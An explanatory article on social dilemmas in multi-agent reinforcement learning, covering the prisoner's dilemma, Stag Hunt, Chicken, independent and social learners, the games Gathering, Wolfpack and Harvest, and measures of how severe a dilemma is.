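# Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and the Games Used to Show the Benefits of Social Learning

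## Social dilemmas, independent learners and social learning

A social dilemma is a situation in which individually rational choices leave everyone worse off than mutual cooperation would. In overfishing, for example, each fleet gains by catching more, but the stock collapses when every fleet does so. Psychologists, economists and biologists have long studied social dilemmas using small games with a table of payoffs. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, use social dilemma games to test whether agents learn to cooperate. They compare agents that learn only from their own rewards with agents that also learn from something the others provide, such as a payment or information about what the others earn. The practice descends from Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of 1980.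 *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on large language models, still uses four such games.

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rapoport, 2018), the police catch two men with stolen goods and suspect them of burglary, but cannot prove it without a confession. They keep the men apart and explain the terms to each. If both confess, each serves two years. If neither confesses, each serves six months for possession of stolen goods. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner gets five years.

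Confession is the better choice whatever the partner does. A prisoner who confesses serves two years instead of five if his partner also confesses, and goes free instead of serving six months if his partner stays silent. Yet if both men reason this way, each serves two years, when each would have served six months if both had stayed silent. Rapoport describes this as a divergence between individual and collective rationality, and finds the same divergence in price wars, arms races and the overgrazing of common pasture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry points out that people who rationally pursue any separate goals, even generous ones, may all achieve less than if they had not done so.

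### Four payoffs and three games

In the simplest formal version two players choose at the same moment between cooperating and defecting. (For the prisoners, silence is cooperation, with the partner and not with the police.) Four letters cover everything that can happen to a player:

- R, the reward, is the payoff when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, is the payoff when both defect.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates with a defector.
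- T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects against a cooperator.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, adopt a definition from Michael Macy and Andreas Flache. A game of this form is a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

1. R > P. Mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection.
2. R > S. Mutual cooperation pays more than cooperating with a defector.
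3. 2R > T + S. Two cooperators together earn more than a cooperator and a defector together, so the players cannot do better by taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both. There is at least one reason to defect.

The two reasons to defect are called greed (T exceeds R, so exploiting a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating) and fear (P exceeds S, so defecting protects a player against a defector). *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* makes explicit that both terms refer only to differences between payoffs and not to anything in the players' minds, and this restriction is even more important when the players are programs.

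Three games satisfy the definition in different ways. In Chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses face, but a crash is worst for both. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can settle for a hare alone. The payoffs below come from Leibo and colleagues, with the row player's payoff listed first. The differences in the last two rows are calculated from these payoffs.

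| Row player, column player | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 4 | 1, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 4, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Greed (T − R) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Fear (P − S) | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with probability p. Cooperation then yields 3p on average, because its payoff is 3 when the partner cooperates and 0 otherwise. Defection yields 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1. Defection is therefore better by exactly 1, whatever the agent believes p to be.

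In Stag Hunt, cooperation earns 4p and defection earns 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Cooperation is better when p is above one half, so a player should cooperate if the partner is more likely than not to do so. In Chicken, cooperation earns 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, and defection earns 4p. Cooperation is therefore better only when p is below one half, so a driver should swerve if the other driver probably will not. In all three games, the gain from defecting is p times greed plus (1 − p) times fear.

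Robyn Dawes's *Social Dilemmas* uses a narrower definition, which requires defection to give a player a higher payoff whatever the others do. Of the three games, only the Prisoner's Dilemma meets it. The reinforcement learning literature usually uses the wider definition, but the narrower one captures a real difference between the games. Two players stuck in the bad outcome of Stag Hunt can escape it if they come to expect each other to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that isn't enough, and either the payoffs or the later consequences of a player's choice have to change.

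### Agents that learn from their own reward

In reinforcement learning, the player is a program called an agent. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the total reward over an episode of play. Most algorithms also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.99, the default in Leibo and colleagues' experiments, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 percent of its value, while at 0.5 a reward only 10 steps away keeps about a thousandth.

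The standard mathematical model for several agents is a Markov game, which is played over many steps. At each step, the agents' joint actions determine the next state and each agent's reward, possibly with some randomness. Each agent may observe only part of the state. The payoff tables above are Markov games with a single state. In larger games, an agent cooperates through its behavior over many steps, so Leibo and colleagues apply the four conditions to the long-run payoffs of entire policies.

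The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is to ignore the fact that the other agents are also learning. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that any single-agent method can be used if each agent learns separately. An agent trained this way is an independent learner, which learns only from its own environmental reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

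An independent learner often uses Q-learning. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the discounted return from taking action a in situation s. After each step, it adds the reward it received to the discount factor γ times its highest estimate for the next situation, and moves Q(s, a) part of the way toward that sum. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally tries a random one. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly, in the direction that most increases the agent's own expected return. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) call an agent that learns this way a naive learner in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Neither kind of algorithm uses the partner's reward.

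Suppose two of these learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma above one round at a time, with no memory of earlier rounds. Let x be the probability that an agent cooperates and y the probability that its partner does. The agent's expected reward is then 1 + 3y − x, and its partner's is 1 + 3x − y. The agent controls only x, and its reward falls as x rises, so each of its updates lowers x. By the same reasoning, each of the partner's updates lowers y. When an agent lowers its probability of cooperating by 0.1, it gains 0.1 and its partner loses 0.3. If both start at one half, each expects a reward of 2. Each update raises the reward of the agent that makes it, but together the updates reduce both agents' rewards to 1, whereas full cooperation would give each of them 3.

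The example also shows that each agent, by learning, makes the other's environment non-stationary, meaning that the same action can earn different rewards over time. Early on, while the partner still cooperates half the time, defection earns 2.5 on average. Later, once the partner has learned to stop cooperating, defection earns 1, even though the rules of the game are the same.

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) explains that the best action can change, as well as its payoff. This never happens in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection is always best, but it can in Stag Hunt. If the partner's rate of cooperation falls from 0.6 to 0.4, cooperation goes from being the better action to the worse one, and an agent that relies on older experience will keep choosing wrongly for a while. When it adjusts, it changes the problem its partner faces. Q-learning provably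 converges for a single agent that observes everything, given enough exploration and a shrinking learning rate, but that guarantee no longer holds once others are learning too. In *Deception in Social Learning*, a review of the field, Chelărescu (2021) writes that single-agent algorithms can work in such settings but can also become unstable or fail outright. Leibo and colleagues accepted this complication on purpose because they wanted to describe the social effects of a given learning rule, not design a better one.

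### When independent learners cooperate anyway

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play the game repeatedly, and each can base a move on what happened in earlier rounds. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player who defects now may lose the partner's cooperation later. The most successful program in Axelrod's tournaments was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.

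Naive learners seldom learn to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents from random policies 50 times and found that they learned to defect with high probability. The agents had the exact gradient of their expected return, so sampling noise cannot explain the failure. Agents built on language models show the same tendency. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), naive learners settled on mutual defection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and in a repeated Stag Hunt, 90 percent of the runs ended with both agents hunting hare.

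Independent learners can also learn to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves that Q-learners with a memory of one round can start from constant defection and learn the policy called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. With the payoffs in the table, a player who defects once against a Pavlov partner, and otherwise plays Pavlov too, earns 4 instead of 3 in that round. Both players defect in the next round, so the player earns 1 instead of 3, and then cooperation resumes. The player gains 1 immediately and loses 2 a round later, which discounting reduces to 2γ, so defecting lowers the player's return when γ exceeds one half. For other payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(R − P).

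The proof relies on fairly favourable conditions: optimistic initial estimates of the value of cooperation, rare exploration, and a single table of estimates shared by both players. Sharing a table probably makes coordination easier than it would be for two separate learners, but it does not seem to be essential. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each agent its own table, derived the same threshold for a game in which a cooperator loses c and the other player gains b, and saw their simulated agents reliably learn Pavlov. They also found that mutual defection is the only real equilibrium when the game is not repeated. Cooperation can still persist for a time in this one-shot version if agents explore too little to correct their mistaken estimates.

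Differences between learners can matter as much as memory. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated a population of 2,500 selfish gradient learners. Each agent's strategy was a pair of probabilities of cooperating, one for after its co-player cooperated and one for after its co-player defected. The gap between them measures how strongly the agent reciprocates. For each unit of extra cooperation, an agent loses c and gains b times its co-player's gap. Cooperating more therefore raises its payoff only when that gap exceeds c/b, which Wolfe and Plotkin set at one half.

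When all agents learned at the same rate, the population converged to unconditional defection. When the rates varied widely around the same average, it approached generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that nearly always returns cooperation and, at these payoffs, forgives about half of all defections. The slow learners caused this difference because they still reciprocated when the whole population had stopped forgiving, which left enough agents with whom cooperation was worthwhile.

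Even much simpler learners can end up cooperating. In *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008) studied agents that become more likely to repeat an action when its payoff is above a fixed aspiration level and less likely when it is below. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the table and an aspiration level of 2, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that gives both players more than that level, with a payoff of 3 each. Once a pair settles fully into cooperating, it never stops, although either player could get 4 by defecting. However, small random mistakes in choosing actions can change the system's behaviour dramatically.

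When social learning outperforms independent learners in an experiment, it outperforms learners with a particular memory, discount factor and learning rate, and some independent learners are much easier to beat than others.

### Several meanings of social learning

In the study of animals and people, social learning means learning from observing and interacting with others. Chelărescu gives the example of fish in unfamiliar water, which find food by heading for clusters of fish that are already eating. Chelărescu then uses the term in a narrower technical sense, for algorithms that let agents reshape each other's reward functions to promote cooperation. Some of the review's own examples do not fit this definition, since agents that pick up cues from experts or earn a bonus for influencing others need not alter anyone else's reward.

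Evolutionary game theorists use "social learning" in another sense, to mean the process by which strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population as individuals imitate those who are successful. Geng and colleagues contrast this with "self-learning" from one's own experience. Results about one don't automatically apply to the other, because an individual learner might never reach a strategy that spreads by imitation, or might abandon it.

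Social learning is used broadly here to mean learning in which other agents' payments, rewards, reactions or behaviour enter an agent's reward or its update. The Prisoner's Dilemma formula suggests why this might help. An agent's expected reward is 1 + 3y − x, where x is its own cooperation and y is its partner's, so each unit of its own cooperation lowers its reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. If the agent adds its partner's reward, multiplied by a weight w, to its objective, then cooperating raises that objective whenever w exceeds one third. This added term is an intrinsic reward, a part of the agent's own objective that the environment does not supply. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) draws on social psychology and behavioural economics for terms of this kind.

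Payments can have the same effect. If the partner pays the agent between 1 and 3 for cooperating, the agent gains by cooperating and the partner gains by paying. But the partner loses the payment immediately and benefits only later, once the agent has learned to cooperate more. A partner that treats the agent as a fixed part of the environment cannot take that later benefit into account.

Foerster and colleagues addressed this omission using ordinary actions instead of payments. Each of their agents evaluates its return after the other agent's next learning step and chooses its own update partly to influence that step. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) uses no built-in assumption about how the other agent learns. Its agents are sequence models that learn to adapt to a new partner within an episode by training against varied partners.

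| Channel | What enters the agent's reward or update | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Rewards that other agents hand over | An agent rewards another out of a private budget |
| Concern for others' rewards | A term that depends on what others earn | Preferences for altruism and fairness |
| Influence | A bonus for affecting what others do | A weighted sum of environmental reward and causal influence, in Chelărescu's review |
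| Anticipation of others' learning | The expected effect on another agent's next update | The learning rule of Foerster and colleagues |
| Observation | What others do, as a source of information | An agent picks up cues from an expert |

These channels require different things of an agent. An agent that cares about others' rewards has to know what those rewards are, which an independent learner does not need to know. An agent that anticipates another agent's learning must have access to that agent's policy or estimate it from behaviour. Payments require less knowledge but more trust, because an agent that lets others supply part of its reward also gives them a way to deceive it.

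## Gathering and Wolfpack: dilemmas played out over time

Cooperation is a single move in a payoff table, but rarely in a real dilemma. A fleet that fishes sustainably makes thousands of decisions about where to sail and when to stop, none of which is cooperation on its own. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperation as a property of a whole policy. They add that it comes in degrees, that players see only part of the world, and that a player can often see what the other has started to do and respond to it. In their 2017 paper, they introduced two small video games with these features, Gathering and Wolfpack, and trained pairs of independent learners in each.

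### From policies to a payoff table

A sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game and two non-overlapping sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. To form the sets, a researcher chooses a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and two thresholds. Policies that score below the lower threshold are cooperative, those above the upper threshold are defecting, and those in between belong to neither set.

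The researcher then lets the policies play each other and records the expected discounted return from a starting state s. The returns R(s), P(s), S(s) and T(s) correspond to the four payoffs of a matrix game, so T(s), for example, is what a defecting policy earns against a cooperating one. Leibo and colleagues call the two-by-two table of these returns an empirical payoff matrix. The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least some states, the table meets the four conditions for matrix games. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes such a dilemma as "not assumed but measured", because the rules alone don't reveal whether a game contains greed or fear, and researchers have to train agents, sort them and play them against each other to find out.

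### Gathering

In Gathering, two players move around a grid and collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1, and a new one grows in its place after N_apple steps. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove a player from the game for N_tagged steps. A hit doesn't directly change either player's reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself while the other player is gone.

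Each agent saw a coloured image of the area around it, 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It had eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, shooting, and standing still. Each agent learned with its own deep Q-network, which does Q-learning with a neural network instead of the table of estimates. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units, and each learned from a store of its agent's recent experience. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps. The agents trained in Gathering for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes.

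Leibo and colleagues measured aggression as the number of shots per step while both players were in the game. They found that agents were more aggressive when apples grew back slowly and when a tagged player stayed out for longer. They call the length of removal the cost of conflict, though a longer removal harms the target and benefits the shooter, who has the apples alone for that time. The differences between settings appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an agent's rate of fire did change later, it almost always went up.

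The payoff tables use cooperating policies from settings with plentiful apples and short removals, and defecting policies from settings with scarce apples and long removals. These policies played against each other at every setting until the average rewards settled. Some settings produced no dilemma, and most of the others produced a Prisoner's Dilemma. The greed comes from the chance to remove a rival and take every apple. The fear arises because a peaceful player who meets an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive players each get some, since they tend to take turns tagging each other.

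### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two players are wolves chasing a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, receives a reward. A wolf that captures the prey alone gets r_lone. If both wolves are within the radius, each gets r_team. The larger team reward reflects the idea that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two can guard it.

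In Wolfpack, defection means hunting alone, and it is measured as two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture. The measure is 0 if the wolves always capture together and 1 if they never do. A larger group bonus (the ratio of r_team to r_lone) led to more joint captures, and so did a larger capture radius, which lets a partner share in the catch from further away. In some runs the wolves learned to meet first and then hunt together, and in others one wolf learned to find the prey and wait beside it for its partner.

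Leibo and colleagues drew their cooperators from settings where the bonus and radius were large and their defectors from settings where both were small. The resulting tables included all three classic games, Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

### What the payoff table leaves out

When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger networks, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Both games can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a researcher who worked only with payoff tables could use the same model for both and miss this difference.

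Their explanation is that defection is harder to learn in Gathering, while cooperation is harder to learn in Wolfpack. A peaceful player in Gathering can collect apples and almost ignore the other player, but an aggressive one must learn to aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, a lone wolf can ignore its partner, but a pack hunter has to adjust its movements to the other wolf's. Extra network capacity helps with the more complex behaviour in each game. This explanation is plausible, although it rests on a comparison of just two network sizes.

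In both games, agents with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to future rewards, defected more. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, patience supports cooperation. Patience supports aggression in Gathering because shooting takes time now and yields extra apples only later. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could eat them, even patient agents did not learn to shoot. Agents with a larger store of past experience defected less in both games. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the larger store gave them more practice at dodging the beam in Gathering and at coordinating the hunt in Wolfpack.

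*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) separates the payoff table from the learning problem even more clearly. It places two independent learners on a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. Agents that reach the stag together get 25 each, an agent that reaches it alone gets −1, and a plant is worth 2. An agent stops moving once it has received a reward, and the episode ends when both have stopped. The game's eight variants differ in whether the agents start in fixed or random places, whether the stag starts in a fixed or random place, and whether the stag walks toward the nearest agent or wanders at random.

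In five variants, the agents came close to always hunting together. In the other three, all with a wandering stag, their combined reward rarely rose above the 4 that two foragers earn. But when Yasir and colleagues removed the reward for plants in those three during the first half of training and then restored it, the agents kept hunting together often enough to earn far more than foragers.

They used the two kinds of policies to build payoff tables for the three difficult variants, and every table was a Stag Hunt. In one of them, two hunting policies earned about 10.8 each, a hunting policy paired with a foraging one earned about 0.5, and a foraging policy earned about 1.9 whatever its partner did. Hunting is therefore the better choice when the partner hunts with a probability above about 14 percent. This makes hunting risk-dominant by a wide margin under the usual test, which compares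 the two actions when the partner is equally likely to choose either, although Yasir and colleagues apply the term to foraging. The payoffs therefore cannot explain why agents that started from scratch ended up foraging. A more likely reason is that two untrained agents seldom land on a wandering stag at the same moment, so they rarely experience the reward for hunting together.

In other Stag Hunts, the payoffs are the obstacle to cooperation, and concern for a partner can help. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) analyses agents that start with a belief about how likely the partner is to hunt, choose the best response and update the belief after each round. Suppose joint hunting gives each agent a reward of 2, foraging gives 1 and hunting alone gives −2. A selfish agent hunts only if it believes the chance that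 its partner will hunt is above 75 percent. For an agent that values its partner's reward as much as its own, the threshold is only 37.5 percent, partly because the partner's loss from hunting alone counts against foraging.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that the range of starting beliefs that leads to joint hunting grows as either player cares more about the other. In their two-player simulations, making one agent prosocial in this way helped almost as much as making both prosocial. The prosocial agent's own long-run reward also rose, so a designer who controls one agent and wants only that agent to do well may still have reason to make it prosocial. They saw the same benefit in several grid games and an Atari game. The benefit was less dependable in groups of five. One prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network could make a large difference, but when every agent was connected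 to every other, even several prosocial agents sometimes failed to help.

### More than two players

A payoff table for N players with two options each has 2^N cells, so it soon becomes unwieldy as N grows. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaced the table with a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Its two curves show what a player earns by cooperating and by defecting, for each number of other players who cooperate.

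Let C(k) and D(k) be those two payoffs when k others cooperate. A game with a set of cooperating policies and a separate set of defecting ones is then an N-player sequential social dilemma if:

1. C(N − 1) > D(0). Everyone does better under full cooperation than under full defection.
2. C(N − 1) > C(0). A cooperator does better among cooperators than alone among defectors.
3. D(k) > C(k) when k is small (fear), or when k is large (greed), or both.

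Hughes and colleagues write the second condition as R_c(N) > R_c(0), where R_c(ℓ) is the average payoff of the cooperators when there are ℓ of them. R_c(0) has to mean the payoff of a lone cooperator, because read literally it would be an average over no players. The paper's own supplement uses it this way for two-player games. The same notation appears in later work, including the benchmark suite *SocialJax* (2025) and *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024).

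A public goods game with five players illustrates the definition. Each player chooses whether to contribute. Each contribution takes 1 from the contributor's payoff and adds 0.4 to every player's, including the contributor's. If k others contribute, a player gets 0.4k by not contributing and 0.4(k + 1) − 1 by contributing.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff for contributing, C(k) | Payoff for not contributing, D(k) |
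|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

On a Schelling diagram these are two parallel lines, with defection 0.6 higher, so each player gains 0.6 by withholding a contribution, however many others contribute. But each contribution of 1 creates 2 in benefits, so the five players earn 1 each if they all contribute and nothing if they all defect. All three conditions hold, and both fear and greed are present, which makes this a five-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

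Hughes and colleagues follow the sociologist Peter Kollock in dividing such dilemmas into two kinds. In a public goods dilemma, as here, individuals must give something up to provide a resource that everyone shares. In a commons dilemma, individuals are tempted to deplete a shared resource. The payoffs can be identical. If each player could take 1 from a common stock, but doing so lowered everyone's payoff by 0.4, including the taker's, taking would again be worth 0.6 more than abstaining. But agents have to learn different behaviour, since cooperators must do something useful in a public goods dilemma and hold back in a commons dilemma. Hughes and colleagues built a game of each kind, Cleanup (a public good) and Harvest (a commons), and used Schelling diagrams to confirm that both are dilemmas.

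Both games are also intertemporal, meaning that defection is the best choice in the short term but its harm to the group builds up later. Formally, over any sufficiently short period, a player earns the most by following a defecting policy, whatever policies the others follow. An agent in such a game has to connect an immediate gain with a much later loss, which is difficult for reinforcement learning. Gathering does not seem to fit this definition, because picking an apple usually earns a player more over the next few steps than shooting does. Short-sighted agents are therefore relatively peaceful in Gathering, whereas short-sightedness encourages defection in an intertemporal dilemma.

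### How far the test can be trusted

A Schelling diagram or an empirical payoff table compares only the policies that researchers put into it. In Gathering, the cooperators and defectors came from different settings, so neither group was necessarily well adapted to the setting in which the researchers compared them. Moving the threshold that defines a cooperator can also change all four payoffs. Finding a dilemma between two particular groups of policies therefore doesn't show that every way of cooperating in the game would reduce the cooperator's own reward.

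The game Externality Mushrooms shows how misleading the choice of policies can be. Its five players eat mushrooms of different colours. A red one gives 1 to the player who eats it. A green one gives 2, shared equally among all five, so the eater gets 0.4. The game looks like a standard social dilemma, because choosing red over green immediately gains a player 0.6, exactly as in the public goods example, and agents trained from scratch ate almost nothing but red.

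Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* that the mushroom game is not a social dilemma. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so a player who eats green ones leads the others to eat more green ones later, and receives 0.4 each time they do. Over a whole episode, even purely self-interested agents are generally better off with the cooperative policy. Agents trained from scratch missed this because the benefit arrived many steps after the action that caused it. Agents that first learned in smaller groups, where a green mushroom is worth more to its eater, discovered it.

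When social and independent learning are compared in a game, the independent learners may do badly because their interests conflict or because they failed to learn what was good for them. A method that helps in the second case solves a learning problem rather than a social dilemma.

Another objection is that the N-player definition admits games in which full cooperation does not give the group its highest total, because Hughes and colleagues included no equivalent of the two-player condition 2R > T + S. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives a three-player example. Three cooperators earn 2 each, a total of 6. If one of them defects, the defector earns 4 and the others 1.5 each, a total of 7. If all defect, they earn nothing. The game meets Hughes and colleagues' conditions, yet the group does best when one member defects. Willis and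 colleagues see it as a dilemma mixed with a coordination problem, since the players must also settle who gets to defect. Their own definition requires that every switch from defection to cooperation raise the group's total.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) defines dilemmas using the price of anarchy, which doesn't require sorting policies. This is the ratio of the highest total return the players could achieve to the total in their worst equilibrium. (An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own.) A Markov game contains a dilemma whenever the ratio is above 1. However, finding the worst equilibrium of a game like Gathering is rarely practical. The definition also covers games with no conflict of interest. Suppose two players choose between two actions, and each earns 1 if they choose the same one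 and nothing otherwise. Choosing at random is an equilibrium in which each earns 0.5 on average, so the game counts as a dilemma even though the players want the same thing. Willis and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 against a similar definition by Kollock.

The original definitions also treat the players as interchangeable. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, let R, P, S and T differ between players and require each player's own payoffs to meet the conditions. In their example, one of two prisoners has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence, so his best outcome is five years, while the other's worst is three. Someone comparing the sentences directly might think the repeat offender had been exploited even when he was the one who confessed. Rescaling each man's outcomes to run from 0 to 1 shows that their incentives are the same. This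 matters in practice for agents that learn by comparing their rewards with those of other agents.

### How severe a dilemma is

Social dilemmas can differ greatly in how much it takes to make cooperation worthwhile. The price of anarchy measures severity by the loss in the worst equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, proposed another measure, the selfishness level. It is the smallest fraction of the group's total payoff that, when added to each player's own payoff, makes an outcome that is best for the group an equilibrium. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, showed that in a two-player dilemma the selfishness level equals (T − R)/(2R − T) when T exceeds R, and 0 otherwise.

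Willis and colleagues (2023) define the self-interest level for players who all agree to keep a share s of their rewards and divide the rest equally among the others. It is the largest share they can keep before cooperation stops being the best choice whatever the others do. In Leibo and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. After the exchange, the player loses s and gains 3(1 − s) by cooperating, so it should cooperate as long as s is below three quarters.

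The three measures can be calculated for the matrix games with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use:

| Measure | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of anarchy (higher is worse) | 3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Selfishness level (higher is worse) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Self-interest level (lower is worse) | 3/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The measures disagree most about Stag Hunt. It is the worst of the three games by the price of anarchy, because two players stuck hunting hares lose so much. It is not a problem by the selfishness level, because joint hunting is already an equilibrium. The price of anarchy seems more useful for independent learners, since they often fail to reach that equilibrium. Stag Hunt is also an obstacle by the self-interest level, which requires cooperation to be best even against a defector. By that measure it is even harder than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because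 a player who hunts stag while the partner hunts hare gives up 1 to bring the partner only 2.

Group size also affects how much reward players must share before contributing benefits them. In the five-player public goods game, a contributor gives up 0.6 and each of the other four gains 0.4. If everyone keeps a share s of their own reward, the contributor gets back 0.4(1 − s) and loses 0.6s, and so gains by contributing only when s is below 0.4. With ten players and the same total benefit of 2 per contribution, s must be below 0.2.

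How much of their rewards players can keep can also depend on who benefits from whom. Willis and colleagues compared two three-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gives up 1 and creates a benefit of 3. In the first version, the other two players split the benefit, and in the second, a single neighbour gets all of it. If players must share equally with everyone, they can keep at most three fifths of their rewards in both versions. If they can choose whom to share with, they can keep up to three quarters in the second version, because each needs to share only with the player whose cooperation benefits it.

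These calculations require a payoff table, which Markov games lack. Roesch and colleagues extended the selfishness level to two-player sequential dilemmas by taking its highest value over all the states in which a dilemma arises. This is cautious because one rare opportunity for exploitation can determine the rating of the whole game. The highest value is also hard to compute, and in their experiments on Cleanup and Harvest they set the strength of the social reward by hand.

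In their 2025 study, Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level by training agents. They began with seven agents that had learned to act selfishly, reduced the share s in steps, and looked for the largest value at which the group did about as well as it ever would. For a version of Harvest, they estimated a level between 0.29 and 0.33. The group's average total rose abruptly from 295 when agents kept 33 percent of their rewards to 540 when they kept 29 percent. At 29 percent, an agent still values an apple it eats about two and a half times as much as one eaten by another agent. A version of Cleanup required slightly more sharing, with an estimated level between 0.25 and 0.29.

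The estimates come from five training runs at each value of s and depend on the agents' starting policies. Willis and colleagues chose selfish starting policies to make cooperation hard to reach. Agents that had trained alone, and so had no selfish habits toward others to unlearn, also reached cooperation when they kept slightly more than the estimated level, but they took longer.

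## Harvest: a shared resource and gifts between agents

Harvest is a commons dilemma in which agents pick apples on a grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1, and apples grow back faster where more of them remain. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced the game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* to study resources such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, where it is hard to exclude anyone and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest.

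### The rules

In Hughes and colleagues' version, the chance that an apple grows back in an empty spot depends on how many apples are within two squares of it.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

A patch that loses its last apple stays bare until the episode ends at 1,000 steps and the field returns to its starting state. Perolat and colleagues' original version uses different regrowth probabilities: 0.01 with one or two apples nearby, 0.05 with three or four, and 0.1 with more than four.

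Suppose four apples are in a two-by-two block, far from any others. An agent that always leaves three of them and picks the fourth whenever it grows back gets an apple about every 20 steps, or about 50 in an episode. If it leaves only one, the three empty spots together produce about 15 apples in an episode. If it takes all four at once, it gets only those 4, because none grow back.

An agent with the block to itself should therefore leave the three apples unpicked. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the future apples gained by leaving them are worth about 5 to it now, while the three apples are worth about 3. But if two agents share the block and split the new apples equally, each agent's half is worth only about 2.5, so either would do better to pick all three.

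To check that the game is a social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues changed the environment so that some agents could not pick apples in sparse areas. This forced those agents to cooperate, while the others could pick any apple. The two groups' rewards, plotted in a Schelling diagram, met the conditions for a social dilemma.

Later papers defined cooperation and defection differently. In *SocialJax*, cooperators are trained on a common reward, while defectors are trained on their own rewards and typically pick the last apple in a patch. Demir and colleagues define defection as taking the last remaining apples or shooting an agent that has not defected. Both papers also found a dilemma, so the result does not seem to depend on one choice of policies.

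Agents in Harvest can also fire a beam at each other, and its effect differs between versions. In Perolat and colleagues' version, the beam temporarily removes its target from the game, as in Gathering, and one hit is enough to remove the target for 25 steps. In Hughes and colleagues' version, the beam is a fine that reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50 when it hits, and both agents stay in play.

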